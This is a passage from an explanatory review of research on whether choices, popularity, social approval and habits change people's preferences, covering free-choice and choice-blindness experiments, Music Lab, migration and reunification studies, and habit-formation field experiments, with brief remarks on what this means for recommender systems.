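To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, and the print they chose gained an average of 2.20 places on the other. The other half chose after the second ranking, but the print they were going to choose had already gained 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The average gain was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it, so about half of the apparent effect was present before any choice. The difference was just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06).

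### What remains after the correction

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined four experiments that corrected for the artefact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (d = 0.26). An earlier analysis of uncorrected experiments had found 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, analysed 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that selective publication explained the effect.

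In a comparison of two groups, an effect of 0.40 means that the preferences of the average person who chose shift more than those of about 66% of the people who did not. The effect is real but modest, and some experiments do not find it. Holden's *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* (2013) reports one in which participants had to compare the items explicitly, and choosing did not change their preferences.

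### Liking what one wrongly believes one chose

Experimenters can also avoid the artefact by using a choice that reveals nothing about what people already preferred. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) told 21 people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, but flashed only nonsense symbols. The participants pressed left or right, and the screen then showed two destinations they had rated equally, with one marked as their choice. Their ratings of the marked destination rose slightly, while ratings of the other did not change. When a computer openly chose for other participants, neither rating changed.

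The blind-choice result is fragile. Izuma and Murayama point out that it is significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. A later blind-choice experiment with 44 people found no effect (*Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, 2017).

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports a much stronger result, obtained with a card trick. Experimenters showed 40 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the face the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made. They noticed only a third of the swaps, even counting those where they said afterwards that something had seemed odd.

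Everyone then chose again from the same pairs, this time without swaps. People repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time after a normal trial, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. When they had missed the swap, they repeated it only 43.8% of the time, so they now usually chose the face they had first rejected. Johansson and colleagues also tested whether people came to like a face just because they had looked at it for longer. They gave another group the rejected face to hold for ten seconds without pretending it was the chosen one, and 78.3% of choices stayed the same, compared with about 62% after a swap in the matching experiment.

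Because the experimenters swapped the faces at random, existing tastes cannot explain the difference. It seems to come from the belief that one has made a choice. This supports the premise that people form wants as they choose, but it weakens Buchanan's inference that nobody else could know those wants beforehand. The experimenter decided which face to hand over, and so could predict better than the participant which way her preference would move.

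Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception as the explanation. In related work, they found that people's pupils widened when they detected a swap but not when they missed one, so missed swaps produced no sign of the discomfort that dissonance theory requires. They accept that the two theories make almost identical predictions and that settling the question will take more experiments.

In another standard test of dissonance theory, people write an essay against their own opinion. The central prediction is that those who feel they wrote it freely will change their opinion more. In *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (2024), 39 laboratories tested this on 4,898 people and found no support for it. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), who took part in the replication, say in *When Replication Fails* that it does not disprove the theory. The replication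 does not affect the corrected free-choice results either, since those show that ratings shift, whatever the reason.

### How long the change lasts

Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, tested whether choosing still affected preferences two and a half to three years later. In the first phase, 39 students rated 80 holiday destinations. About half of the students then made hypothetical choices between destinations, while a computer chose for the rest. When students had chosen between two equally rated destinations, they rated the one they picked higher than before, and they still did at the follow-up.

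Only 18 people returned, nine from each group. The control group made the choices needed to measure the artefact, but did so about three years after the first ratings. Izuma and Murayama object that such a delay could change how noisy the choices were, and therefore the size of the artefact. They also note that Sharot and colleagues did not report a significant difference between the two groups at the follow-up. The result is weak evidence for a lasting change.

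Other studies, over shorter periods, had mixed results. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), a choice-blindness experiment in Singapore, found no remaining difference in ratings after two weeks. In *When Flexibility Is Stable* (2012), people decided whether to pay for an unidentified odour before smelling it, and a week later they still liked the odours they had paid for better. Johansson and colleagues doubt that this is the same effect, since people may have been justifying the expense.

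Preferences can also shift without any choice between options. *Mechanisms of Long-Term Nonexternally Reinforced Preference Change* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to respond to a cue when certain items appeared, with no outside reward. Afterwards they chose those items about 56% of the time (odds of about 1.25 to 1). The preference was still present three months later in a group trained with a neutral cue, but not in a group trained with a cue linked to an incentive. Small shifts can therefore last for months, although no experiment here establishes how often a single ordinary choice produces a lasting shift.

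### A test with paid lotteries

Alós-Ferrer and Granic doubted that results about faces and imaginary holidays would carry over to economic decisions. They preregistered a test with real money, and a journal reviewed the plan before they collected any data.

One of their lotteries, A, paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants first chose between A and a version with the same prizes but only a 27% chance of the higher one. Anyone who prefers more money picks A. Other participants faced a version with a 37% chance, so they rejected A. The experimenters could therefore decide at random who would choose A and who would reject it, without deceiving anyone. Everyone then chose between A and a new lottery, B, which paid £3.70 with a probability of 38% and £1.70 otherwise. If choosing A makes people like it more, those who had chosen it before should pick it over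 B more often than those who had rejected it.

Each participant went through eight such sets, and the experimenters paid out one of the 16 chosen lotteries at random. They recruited 840 people, including 120 for a baseline group that had not seen the A lotteries before. After they excluded people who had picked a plainly worse lottery, 586 remained in the main comparison. Those who had chosen the A lotteries picked them over the B lotteries an average of 6.05 times out of eight, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them and 6.06 for the baseline group. There was no effect even in the harder choices, where A had the higher average payout but was riskier. The sample was large enough that an effect of the size Enisman and colleagues found would almost certainly have shown up.

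Both results may be right. A participant who sees only the word "Greece" has to imagine a holiday before she can rate it, and she could easily imagine it differently a few minutes later. A lottery comes with its prizes and probabilities, so she has less to imagine. On this reading, choosing shifts preferences that are weak or uncertain, but not well-defined ones.

That reading is plausible, but the lottery experiment also differed in that the choice involved no trade-off. Someone who takes a 32% chance of £4.70 over a 27% chance of the same sum gives up nothing, so she has nothing to rationalise and learns nothing about her tastes except that she wants more money. Dissonance theory and a careful version of self-perception theory would both predict little or no change. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that they tested the effect of choice without trade-offs, and that nobody has yet found a good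 way to test choices with trade-offs in economic settings. Until someone does, it is unclear whether the preferences held steady because they were well defined or because the first choice was so easy.

The choice-blindness results also suggest that a consistent preference can be easy to change. Participants picked the same face again 93.3% of the time when nobody interfered, which would normally suggest a firm preference, yet one unnoticed swap was often enough to reverse it. A service that observed only a person's consistent choices could not tell how easily someone might change them.

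### Fixed models that produce changing values

*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) studied how values change over many choices by reanalysing an experiment. In it, 30 people said how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks, and then made 210 choices between pairs. They picked the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. For all but four people, values inferred from their other choices predicted a given choice better than their stated prices did.

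Part of this improvement could come from correcting careless prices, as in Chen and Risen's argument. But people were also more likely to repeat a choice between the same two snacks when the two occasions were close together. Stable values with independent errors would not produce that pattern.

Zylberberg and colleagues describe the changes with a simple rule that raises the value of the chosen snack by a fixed amount after each choice and lowers the value of the rejected one by the same amount. The best-fitting amount averaged $0.18. If someone values crisps and chocolate at $1.50 each and takes the crisps, the rule revises the values to $1.68 and $1.32. The revised values also predicted how long people took to decide, although the researchers had not used decision times to fit the rule. They interpret the changes as a sign that people construct values while they deliberate, and that these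 values then affect later decisions.

In *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, Lee and Pezzulo (2026) ask whether a standard model of decision-making, the drift-diffusion model, can produce the spread. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total in favour of one reaches a threshold. Suppose Mira rates an apple 0.1 points above a biscuit. Each step of thought adds 0.1 plus a random amount to the total, and she picks the apple if the total reaches 1 or the biscuit if it reaches −1. Without noise, she picks the apple after ten steps. If noise brings the total to 1 after only four steps, the evidence implies a difference of 1/4, or 0.25, which is a spread of 0.15 compared with her ratings. If noise takes the total to −1 after five steps, the implied difference is 0.2 in favour of the biscuit, which she had rated 0.1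 lower, so the spread is 0.3.

Lee and Pezzulo fitted three versions of the model to data from 457 people who had rated snacks, chosen between them and rated them again. All three produced a larger spread for difficult choices than for easy ones, as in the data. The two versions that treated pleasure and nutrition as separate streams of evidence also reproduced the finding that the spread is larger when each snack is better on a different attribute.

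For difficult choices, the average spread was 0.08 in the data but between 0.23 and 0.31 in the simulations. Lee and Pezzulo had no model of how people rate snacks after choosing, so they calculated the simulated spread from the evidence at the moment of choice. This assumes that later ratings resemble the values people reach while deciding. They show that such a process can generate a spread, but the mismatch in size and the untested assumption make their conclusion that the model can "fully" explain the phenomenon without dissonance too strong.

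A fixed model can therefore represent wants that form during a choice, just as a fixed utility function can represent tastes that change over a year. The implied values shift during a decision even though the equations, each person's parameters and the two attributes stay the same.

Predicting Mira's choice is harder, because when two snacks are nearly tied, random noise largely decides which one she takes. Even somebody who knew her parameters exactly could give only the odds. Her values then shift towards the snack she took. One such random choice matters little, because she liked the snacks almost equally. Repeated ones could matter more, especially since *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) finds that repeating a choice biases later ones even apart from its rewards. Field studies would be needed to show whether such effects build into long-run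 habits. The model also doesn't specify whether an AI system should serve the values Mira had before she deliberated or the ones she had afterwards.

### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences when asked for them, which would explain the reversed rankings of bets that Rizzo describes. In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy goods such as wine and computer keyboards for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher numbers offered more. The arbitrary number influenced the overall level of the students' prices, but the prices were still orderly relative to one another, with students offering more for a better wine than for an ordinary one.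 Alós-Ferrer and Granic cite later experiments that raise doubts about how strong such effects are.

The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people discover preferences they already have. In his account, they choose inconsistently at first because they do not know their own tastes, and they gradually learn them through experience. If Plott is right, people's preferences are the fixed but unknown target that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, and early changes of mind do not prevent an AI system from pursuing it.

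The card trick is difficult to explain as discovery, because the experimenters chose the direction of the change at random. Two people with the same taste in faces could end up with opposite preferences. A defender of Plott can reply that participants had no chance to learn from experience, since they never got to know the person in the photograph or went on the holiday. An experiment could distinguish the two views by pushing people in opposite directions, letting them try both options, and testing whether they come to agree again.

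A 1971 study by Victor Vroom and Edward Deci, which followed business school graduates who had chosen between jobs, gives a partial answer. According to Sharot and colleagues (2012), experience with the chosen job reduced its inflated rating, but the rejected job stayed devalued. The drop in the chosen job's rating fits Plott's view, but the lasting devaluation of the rejected job shows the view's limit, because people cannot learn from an option they never try. If Mira picks jazz over folk by chance and the service then plays her only jazz, she may go on underrating folk for years. Her choices would look the same whether she had constructed a taste for jazz or had a stable taste for folk that she never discovered.

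## Experiments on popularity and social approval

Other people's choices can also keep Mira from finding out what she likes, because nobody has time to try everything and many listeners start with whatever is already popular. In 2004 and 2005, researchers at Columbia University ran a website called Music Lab to measure this effect.

### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, offered 14,341 people, most of them young Americans, 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it. In each of two experiments, a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people, who also saw how many earlier participants in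 their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so each experiment produced eight separate histories from the same starting point. The first experiment showed the songs in random order on a grid, and the second listed them from most to least downloaded.

To compare the worlds, Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if a single song has nearly all of them. (Two songs that split the downloads 75 to 25 have a coefficient of 0.25.) They measured unpredictability as the average gap between a song's share of downloads in one world and its share in another. The inequality figures below come from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009), and the unpredictability figures from *Quantifying Social Influence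 in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012).

| | Without download counts | With download counts |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, random grid | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Inequality, ranked list | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability, random grid | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Unpredictability, ranked list | 0.004 | 0.0127 |

With the ranked list, a song's share differed between worlds by an average of 1.27 percentage points, a large gap compared with the average share of about 2.1%.

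Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reports that the same song was the most popular in seven of the eight worlds in the ranked-list experiment. The worlds differed more in how popular the best songs became and in how the middling songs ranked than in which song came first.

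The audience's existing tastes also mattered. Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked-list experiment with 2,930 older and more international listeners. Success was about as unequal as before, but different songs benefited. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but came fifth in one of the new worlds and sixth in the other.

The experiment shows that knowing an audience's average tastes is not enough to predict the songs' shares accurately. In the ranked-list worlds, that knowledge removed only 16% of the prediction error. Salganik and colleagues also conclude that nobody could remove the unpredictability just by learning more about the songs or the participants. This conclusion is too strong, because the worlds contained similar people but not the same people, and an early visitor with unusual tastes could influence everyone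 who came later. A designer who knew each visitor's tastes and order of arrival might have predicted each world much better.

### When the popularity is false

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether false popularity could become real. They let download counts build up and then inverted them in two worlds, so that the most popular song appeared last with the lowest count and the least popular appeared first with the highest. Most songs then succeeded or failed as the false counts implied. But the inversion did not reshape the market as a whole, and the best songs began to recover. Van de Rijt found that later visitors downloaded the formerly top song more often than the formerly bottom one, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

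He argues that such recoveries are normal. A less liked option keeps a false lead only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its share of choices so far. Suppose 15% of people would choose it unaided, but a rigged counter shows that 95% have chosen it. If people settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% choose it. Once there are as many real choices as fake ones, the option's share has fallen to 75%, so only 45% of the next group choose it, and the lead keeps shrinking.

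Van de Rijt tested whether a false lead could keep a less-liked option ahead by asking 5,068 people to choose between pairs of wallpapers, songs, artworks and other items. In each of seven pairs, he gave the less-liked option a false lead of about 93% to 7%. The better-liked option overtook it every time. He also found that in 15 of the 16 original Music Lab worlds, the ranking of songs moved closer to the quality ranking in the second half of the experiment. Social influence may therefore exaggerate differences in popularity for a long time without permanently putting less-liked options ahead.

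In another version of the experiment, however, the less liked option kept its lead in two of the seven cases. People in this version saw only the options that two randomly drawn predecessors had chosen, so an unpopular option was often unavailable. This version is closer to a service that plays Mira mostly what is already popular.

Even a single vote can have a lasting effect. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments an initial up-vote, an initial down-vote or no vote. An artificial up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to up-vote the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Artificial down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also enough up-votes that final ratings hardly changed. According to MIT News, up-votes led to more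 up-votes on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news.

The extra votes could have come from more enthusiastic readers taking part. Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, reports little evidence of this. The same groups of users voted up more often, which he calls "opinion change". But votes are public, and nobody later asked these readers what they privately thought of the comment.

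### Why people follow the numbers

Suppose Mira sees that 500 people have downloaded a folk song. She may play it because she takes the number as evidence that the song is good, or because she wants to talk about it with other listeners. If she likes to stand out, the number could put her off. She may also enjoy the music itself more because it is popular. Only in this last case does her liking for the song change. The other responses can be explained by a stable taste for good music, company or distinction, like the tastes in the fashion models described earlier.

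For Music Lab, the evidence mostly favours learning about quality. Krumme and colleagues divide each download into two steps, choosing a song to play and deciding whether to keep it. They conclude that popularity affected only the first step. With the ranked list, people had almost a 50% chance of playing the most popular song and about a 5% chance of playing one in the middle. Their model gives each song a fixed probability of being downloaded once someone plays it, whatever its download count. The model closely reproduces the inequality and unpredictability observed in the experiment.

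Their direct evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the model's fit. They show that among people who saw no counts, the songs with the most attractive names were not the ones listeners were most likely to download, but this does not test whether seeing a high count makes someone download a song they have played. Salganik and Watts report that people who saw the ranked list downloaded 40.1% of the songs they played, compared with 37.7% for people who saw no counts. In the experiment with older listeners, the figures were 19.3% and 14.3%. These totals don't show whether the counts led people to songs they would have liked anyway or made them like what they heard a little more.

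A wine tasting by Robb Willer and colleagues, which van de Rijt reanalysed, removed the first step because everyone tasted every wine. Participants saw four invented ratings, attributed to other people, before giving their own. Two of the wines were identical, but 66% of people rated the one with the better invented ratings higher, counting ties as half. A third wine contained vinegar, and only 17% preferred it to an untainted wine with lower invented ratings. The ratings influenced the comparison when the wines were identical, but had little effect when the difference was obvious. Some participants may still have reported a preference they did not feel.

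Music Lab offers little evidence that people wanted to stand out. Visitors to the ranked-list worlds played the least popular songs slightly more often than moderately popular ones, which Salganik and Watts say could reflect either nonconformity or the layout of the page. The layout seems more likely, because Krumme and colleagues found that the last song in the list also got extra plays from people who saw the songs in random order without any counts. The experiment was poorly suited to detecting a wish to stand out or fit in, since participants were anonymous and could not discuss the songs.

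### What remains after the number has gone

If popularity changes what people like, the change should last after the popularity rating is no longer shown. In 2009, Vasily Klucharev and colleagues asked people to rate female faces, showed them a rating presented as a group's average, and later asked them to rate the faces again. The second ratings moved towards the group's. A review, *The neuroscience of social conformity*, reports that when a participant disagreed with the group, activity rose in a brain area involved in processing conflict and fell in the nucleus accumbens, which is associated with expecting a reward. The size of these responses predicted how far the participant's rating later moved.

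Careless first ratings may explain part of the movement in the ratings. Chen and Risen found a similar artefact in experiments on choice. If Mira mistakenly gives a face 8 out of 8, the group's rating can't be higher than hers, so the experimenter shows her a lower one. When she later gives the face her usual 6, she seems to have followed the group.

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, demonstrated the problem by telling 13 students that a group rating was on the screen but that they would not be able to see it. Klucharev's analysis still produced a clear "conformity" effect. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared only faces that had started with similar ratings, a correction that Jamil Zaki and colleagues had used in 2011. This shows that the original analysis can produce a conformity effect when there is no conformity,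 but not that real group ratings have no effect. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* corrected for the artefact and still found an effect the next day.

Zaki and colleagues scanned people during the second round of ratings, after they had learned what their peers thought. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, two regions associated with how much people value something, varied with the peers' opinions. This suggests that people changed how much they valued what they were rating, and not only the ratings they gave. The evidence is indirect because the nucleus accumbens is part of the ventral striatum, which also responds to novelty, unpleasant events and the imitation of simple movements.

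Yi Huang, Keith Kendrick and Rongjun Yu tested how long the effect lasts. In *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (2014), students rated 280 faces, saw a supposed group average for each, and rated the faces again after one day, three days, a week or three months. The group's opinion affected their ratings for no more than three days. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a short-lived change in private opinion, since people who only wanted to seem agreeable would have had no reason to keep it up for days. But the students may have remembered roughly what the group thought and treated it as evidence until they forgot. The experiment had only 22 students, according to Bownds's *An opinion due to social conformity lasts only a few days* (2014), so it could have missed a weak effect that lasted longer. The students also saw each group average only once, whereas people see what is popular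 on a music service every time they open it.

### Approval as a reward

People learn from likes and similar signals whether others approve of what they do. In 2021, Björn Lindström and colleagues analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 social media users. The timing of the posts fit a reward-learning model, with people posting sooner when they had been receiving likes at a higher rate. In an online experiment with 176 people, changing the rate of likes changed how people posted. In the same year, William Brady and colleagues studied 7,331 Twitter users and found that those who received more approval for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again, a result supported by two experiments.

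Both teams measured what people posted. A person can learn that outrage wins approval without becoming any angrier. The results are therefore strong evidence that approval shapes behaviour, but weaker evidence that it shapes what people want, apart from their wanting more approval.

In *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, Mauter and Liljeholm (2026) asked whether agreeing with others is itself rewarding. In two studies, 359 people gambled online in groups of three. Each person picked one of two shapes, then saw what the other two had picked and how much each shape paid. Both shapes had the same odds, so the others' choices contained no useful information. People were still more likely to stay with a losing shape when both others had picked it than when neither had.

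After each choice, a background appeared behind both shapes, in a colour that depended on whether the participant had won and how many of the others had agreed with her. If agreement were pleasant in the way winning money is, participants should have come to like the colours that accompanied it. Mauter and Liljeholm found no such preference, and a model in which people copy one another fitted the participants' choices better than one in which agreement counts as a reward. People may therefore follow others without enjoying the agreement or liking what they copy any more than before.

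The test with colours was not very sensitive, though. Winning money had only a small effect on how pleasant people found the colours, and no consistent effect among those playing for charity. A weaker effect of agreement could easily have gone unnoticed. The participants were also strangers who never met, so approval from friends might work differently.

### What an optimiser can aim at

Krumme and colleagues base their model of Music Lab on a Pólya urn. In the simplest version, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls eventually settles, with equal probability, anywhere between 0 and 100%. Even somebody who knows the rule and the starting point exactly can predict the final share only in terms of probabilities, such as a one in ten chance that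 red ends up with more than 90%.

If people chose songs only by download count, two equally good songs would behave like the two colours. In the model of Music Lab, the songs' names and positions on the page also affect what people play, but chance still has a lasting effect. When Krumme and colleagues simulated 100,000 plays with a ranked list, a song's share differed by an average of 0.83 percentage points between worlds. Without social influence, the difference was 0.005 points.

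An optimiser therefore cannot determine each song's final popularity before anyone has chosen, but it can still have a well-defined fixed objective, such as maximising expected downloads across all the ways the market might develop. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* uses this objective in a similar model and proves that a ranking policy aimed at expected downloads always does better when listeners can see the counts. The proof assumes that each song has a fixed probability of being downloaded by someone who plays it. If popularity also made people like a song more, the same objective would create an influence incentive.

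A service that ranks songs also helps determine which of the possible histories happens, so its designers need some way to judge those histories. The choices of people who saw no counts were free of social influence, but they aren't a neutral standard, because those people had to choose what to play by its name and its place on the page. The names were a poor guide to which songs they would want to keep, so their downloads partly reflect which bands had attractive names. If the counts helped other visitors find music that suited their existing tastes, removing social influence would make people's choices a worse guide to their preferences.

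## Field studies of how tastes form outside the laboratory

Music Lab recorded what its visitors downloaded, but not whether they still liked those songs years later. To study lasting tastes, economists look for people whose circumstances changed, perhaps because they moved or a border disappeared, and track what they go on to buy, eat or believe. Sometimes researchers create the change by paying a random group to behave differently. Either way, they have to show that tastes explain the results better than prices, knowledge, skills or the sort of people involved.

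### People who take their tastes with them

A brand of coffee can dominate one American city and sell poorly in another. This may be because the residents have different tastes, or because the shops charge different prices or stock different brands. In *The evolution of brand preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) separated these explanations by combining data on grocery purchases with data on where each shopper had lived before. A newcomer and a lifelong resident who use the same supermarket face the same prices, selection and advertisements. If the newcomer still buys the brands that sell well where she came from, her past is the likely cause.

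When people moved to a new region, the gap between their brand purchases and those of local residents closed by about 60% at once, and the rest took more than 20 years to halve. Suppose a coffee brand has 60% of the market in one region and 20% in another. People who moved from the first to the second would immediately cut their purchases of it from 60% to 36% of the coffee they buy, because prices and availability differ there. Twenty years later, the brand would make up a little over 28% of their coffee purchases. Bronnenberg and colleagues conclude that brand preferences form endogenously and explain 40% of the geographic variation in market shares.

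People who move may differ from people who stay, but comparing movers from different places reduces that problem. It is harder to separate a taste from a belief. A shopper may keep buying her old coffee and never try the local one because she knows the old one is good, rather than because she has developed a special liking for it.

Either way, the persistence protects brands that entered a market early. In van de Rijt's experiments on popularity, false leads shrank because new participants had their own tastes. A brand's early lead can last much longer if its buyers come to prefer the brand.

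Atkin's *Tastes and Nutrition* studies the same process with food in India. In his model, household tastes shift towards what people ate as children. People in each region therefore come to prefer the foods that grow well there, since those were cheap when today's adults were young. He measures taste as the part of a household's food spending that neither prices nor its total food budget explains.

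*The Caloric Costs of Culture* (Atkin, 2013) tested whether migrants within India keep the tastes of their home state, using surveys from 1983 and 1987–88 that recorded purchases of 169 foods by more than 240,000 households. The surveyors sampled households in groups of ten from the same village or neighbourhood, so migrants and locals in a group faced very similar prices. Migrants kept buying the foods of their home state even where these were relatively expensive and, as Atkin told MIT News, even though they were often close to malnutrition. The worst affected, couples who had both moved to a village where their preferred foods were expensive, would have consumed 7% more calories if they had shared their neighbours' preferences. An earlier version, *Trade, Tastes and Nutrition in India*, found that migrants' calorie disadvantage did not disappear until two generations after the move.

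Cooking skills could explain some of this. A family that has always cooked rice may not know how to make good flatbread, and that missing skill would appear as a taste for rice in Atkin's measure. Parents pass on both skills and tastes to their children, so the slow adjustment could reflect either or both.

The research also shows that a planner who treats tastes as given and identical everywhere can misjudge a policy's effects. If India removed its barriers to internal trade, each region's abundant food would become more expensive there, because other regions could now buy it. That food is also the one local people like best, so a forecast that ignored this pattern would overestimate how much trade would improve nutrition in the short run.

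### Attitudes to the state after German reunification

Between 1945 and 1990, East Germans lived under a Communist state that intervened heavily in the economy, while West Germans lived in a market economy. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used the country's division and reunification as a natural experiment. They found that East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after accounting for how much each person stood to gain financially. The difference was especially large among older people, who had lived under Communism for longer. East German attitudes were moving towards West German ones, and the researchers calculated that the gap would take one to two generations to close.

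Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, found that the gap in support for redistribution between East and West Germans still existed 27 years after reunification and that convergence had slowed considerably. Even young East Germans were more in favour of a strong state, which the study attributes to attitudes passing from one generation to the next. Bisin and Verdier's model of upbringing predicts a similar pattern. Because convergence slowed, anyone who had forecast by extending the early trend would have expected the gap to close too soon.

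Germans did not end up in the two states at random. Millions left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who most disliked state control had the most reason to go. Their departure could have left a more pro-state population behind, and could even explain part of the age pattern, since only older East Germans had been adults when leaving was relatively easy. But selective departure less easily explains why East Germans' attitudes later moved closer to West Germans' attitudes.

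Even if Communism did cause the difference, it could have done so in more than one way. An NBER summary of the research, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, quotes two possibilities: indoctrination in schools and becoming used to an intrusive public sector. People might also have kept the same values but formed different beliefs about how well private markets work. All three could produce the same survey answers, but someone deciding whether these attitudes deserve respect, or whether the state manipulated people into them, would need to know which it was.

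### Paying people to form a habit

Randomised experiments avoid the bias that comes from who moves or leaves. *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2017) reports one on handwashing with 2,943 households in 105 villages in West Bengal. Almost all households owned soap and 79% of respondents knew that it removes germs, but only 14% said they used it before eating. When asked why not, 57% of households said they did not have the habit.

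The researchers gave some households a soap dispenser with a hidden sensor that recorded each use. A second group also received regular reports on how often they washed. A third group received the reports and, for each day they used the dispenser around dinnertime, a ticket they could exchange for household goods. Science News' *Small bribes may help people build healthy handwashing habits* puts dinnertime use at 36% with the dispenser alone, 45% with reports and 62% with tickets.

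After four months the researchers stopped the tickets and told households that the sensors were off, though they kept recording. In the next month, households that had earned tickets were still 22.5 percentage points more likely to wash at dinnertime than those with only a dispenser. Over the following two months the difference was 12 points. According to the American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022), the difference eventually disappeared, but the next winter the households that had earned tickets washed nearly twice as often as the dispenser-only group.

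That return is hard to explain with a stock of habit that fades, as in Becker and Murphy's model, because a faded stock could not come back by itself. The researchers suspect that the habit depends on a cue, and that parents reach for the soap when they see their children sniffling.

The main alternative explanation to habit is learning. Hussam and colleagues gave every household two weeks to get used to the dispenser before assigning most of the treatments, and found that families whose children's health improved most were no more likely to keep washing. This makes it less likely that people continued because they had seen the benefits. But the return in winter is also consistent with families having learned to use soap when colds are going round, so the experiment does not fully rule out a change in beliefs.

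Another part of the experiment tested whether people foresee their own habits. The researchers told some households two months ahead when they would start receiving reports. In the three weeks before the reports began, these households washed 39% more often than households that expected no reports. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022), in *Rational Habit Formation*, interpret this as preparation, since washing now makes it easier to wash later. Households that expected three tickets a day instead of one did not prepare, but they had little to prepare for, because tripling the tickets had little effect when it came.

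### Habit and self-control on the phone

People can form habits they are not glad to have. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) therefore designed the experiment in *Digital Addiction* to measure habit and self-control problems separately. They define habit as Becker and Murphy do, and a self-control problem as using something more than one would have chosen in advance. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day across these.

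To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day compared with the control group. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, it would halve every four to five weeks.

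To measure self-control, the researchers independently gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, starting the next day. They were not paid to use it, but 78% had limits tight enough to restrict their usual use in the last three weeks of the experiment. The tool lowered average use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. Someone who always followed her plans would have no reason to pay for such a tool.

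Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model with a habit stock and a temptation term, γ*x*, where *x* is current use. The temptation term affects people's choices when they pick up the phone but not when they plan ahead. Removing temptation reduces use today, which weakens the habit and reduces use tomorrow. The model predicts that use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, in the long run. This figure is an average and depends on assumptions such as a habit that fades at a constant rate. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

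*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a brief restating the research, points out that habit alone does not have to make people worse off, because it may reflect learning or an investment that brings later benefits. The payments may likewise have led some participants to learn that they did not miss the apps much. The brief also notes that the experiment took place in 2020, early in the pandemic and before short videos became so popular, and that the surveys guided participants through setting limits. Without that guidance, the tool would probably have had less effect.

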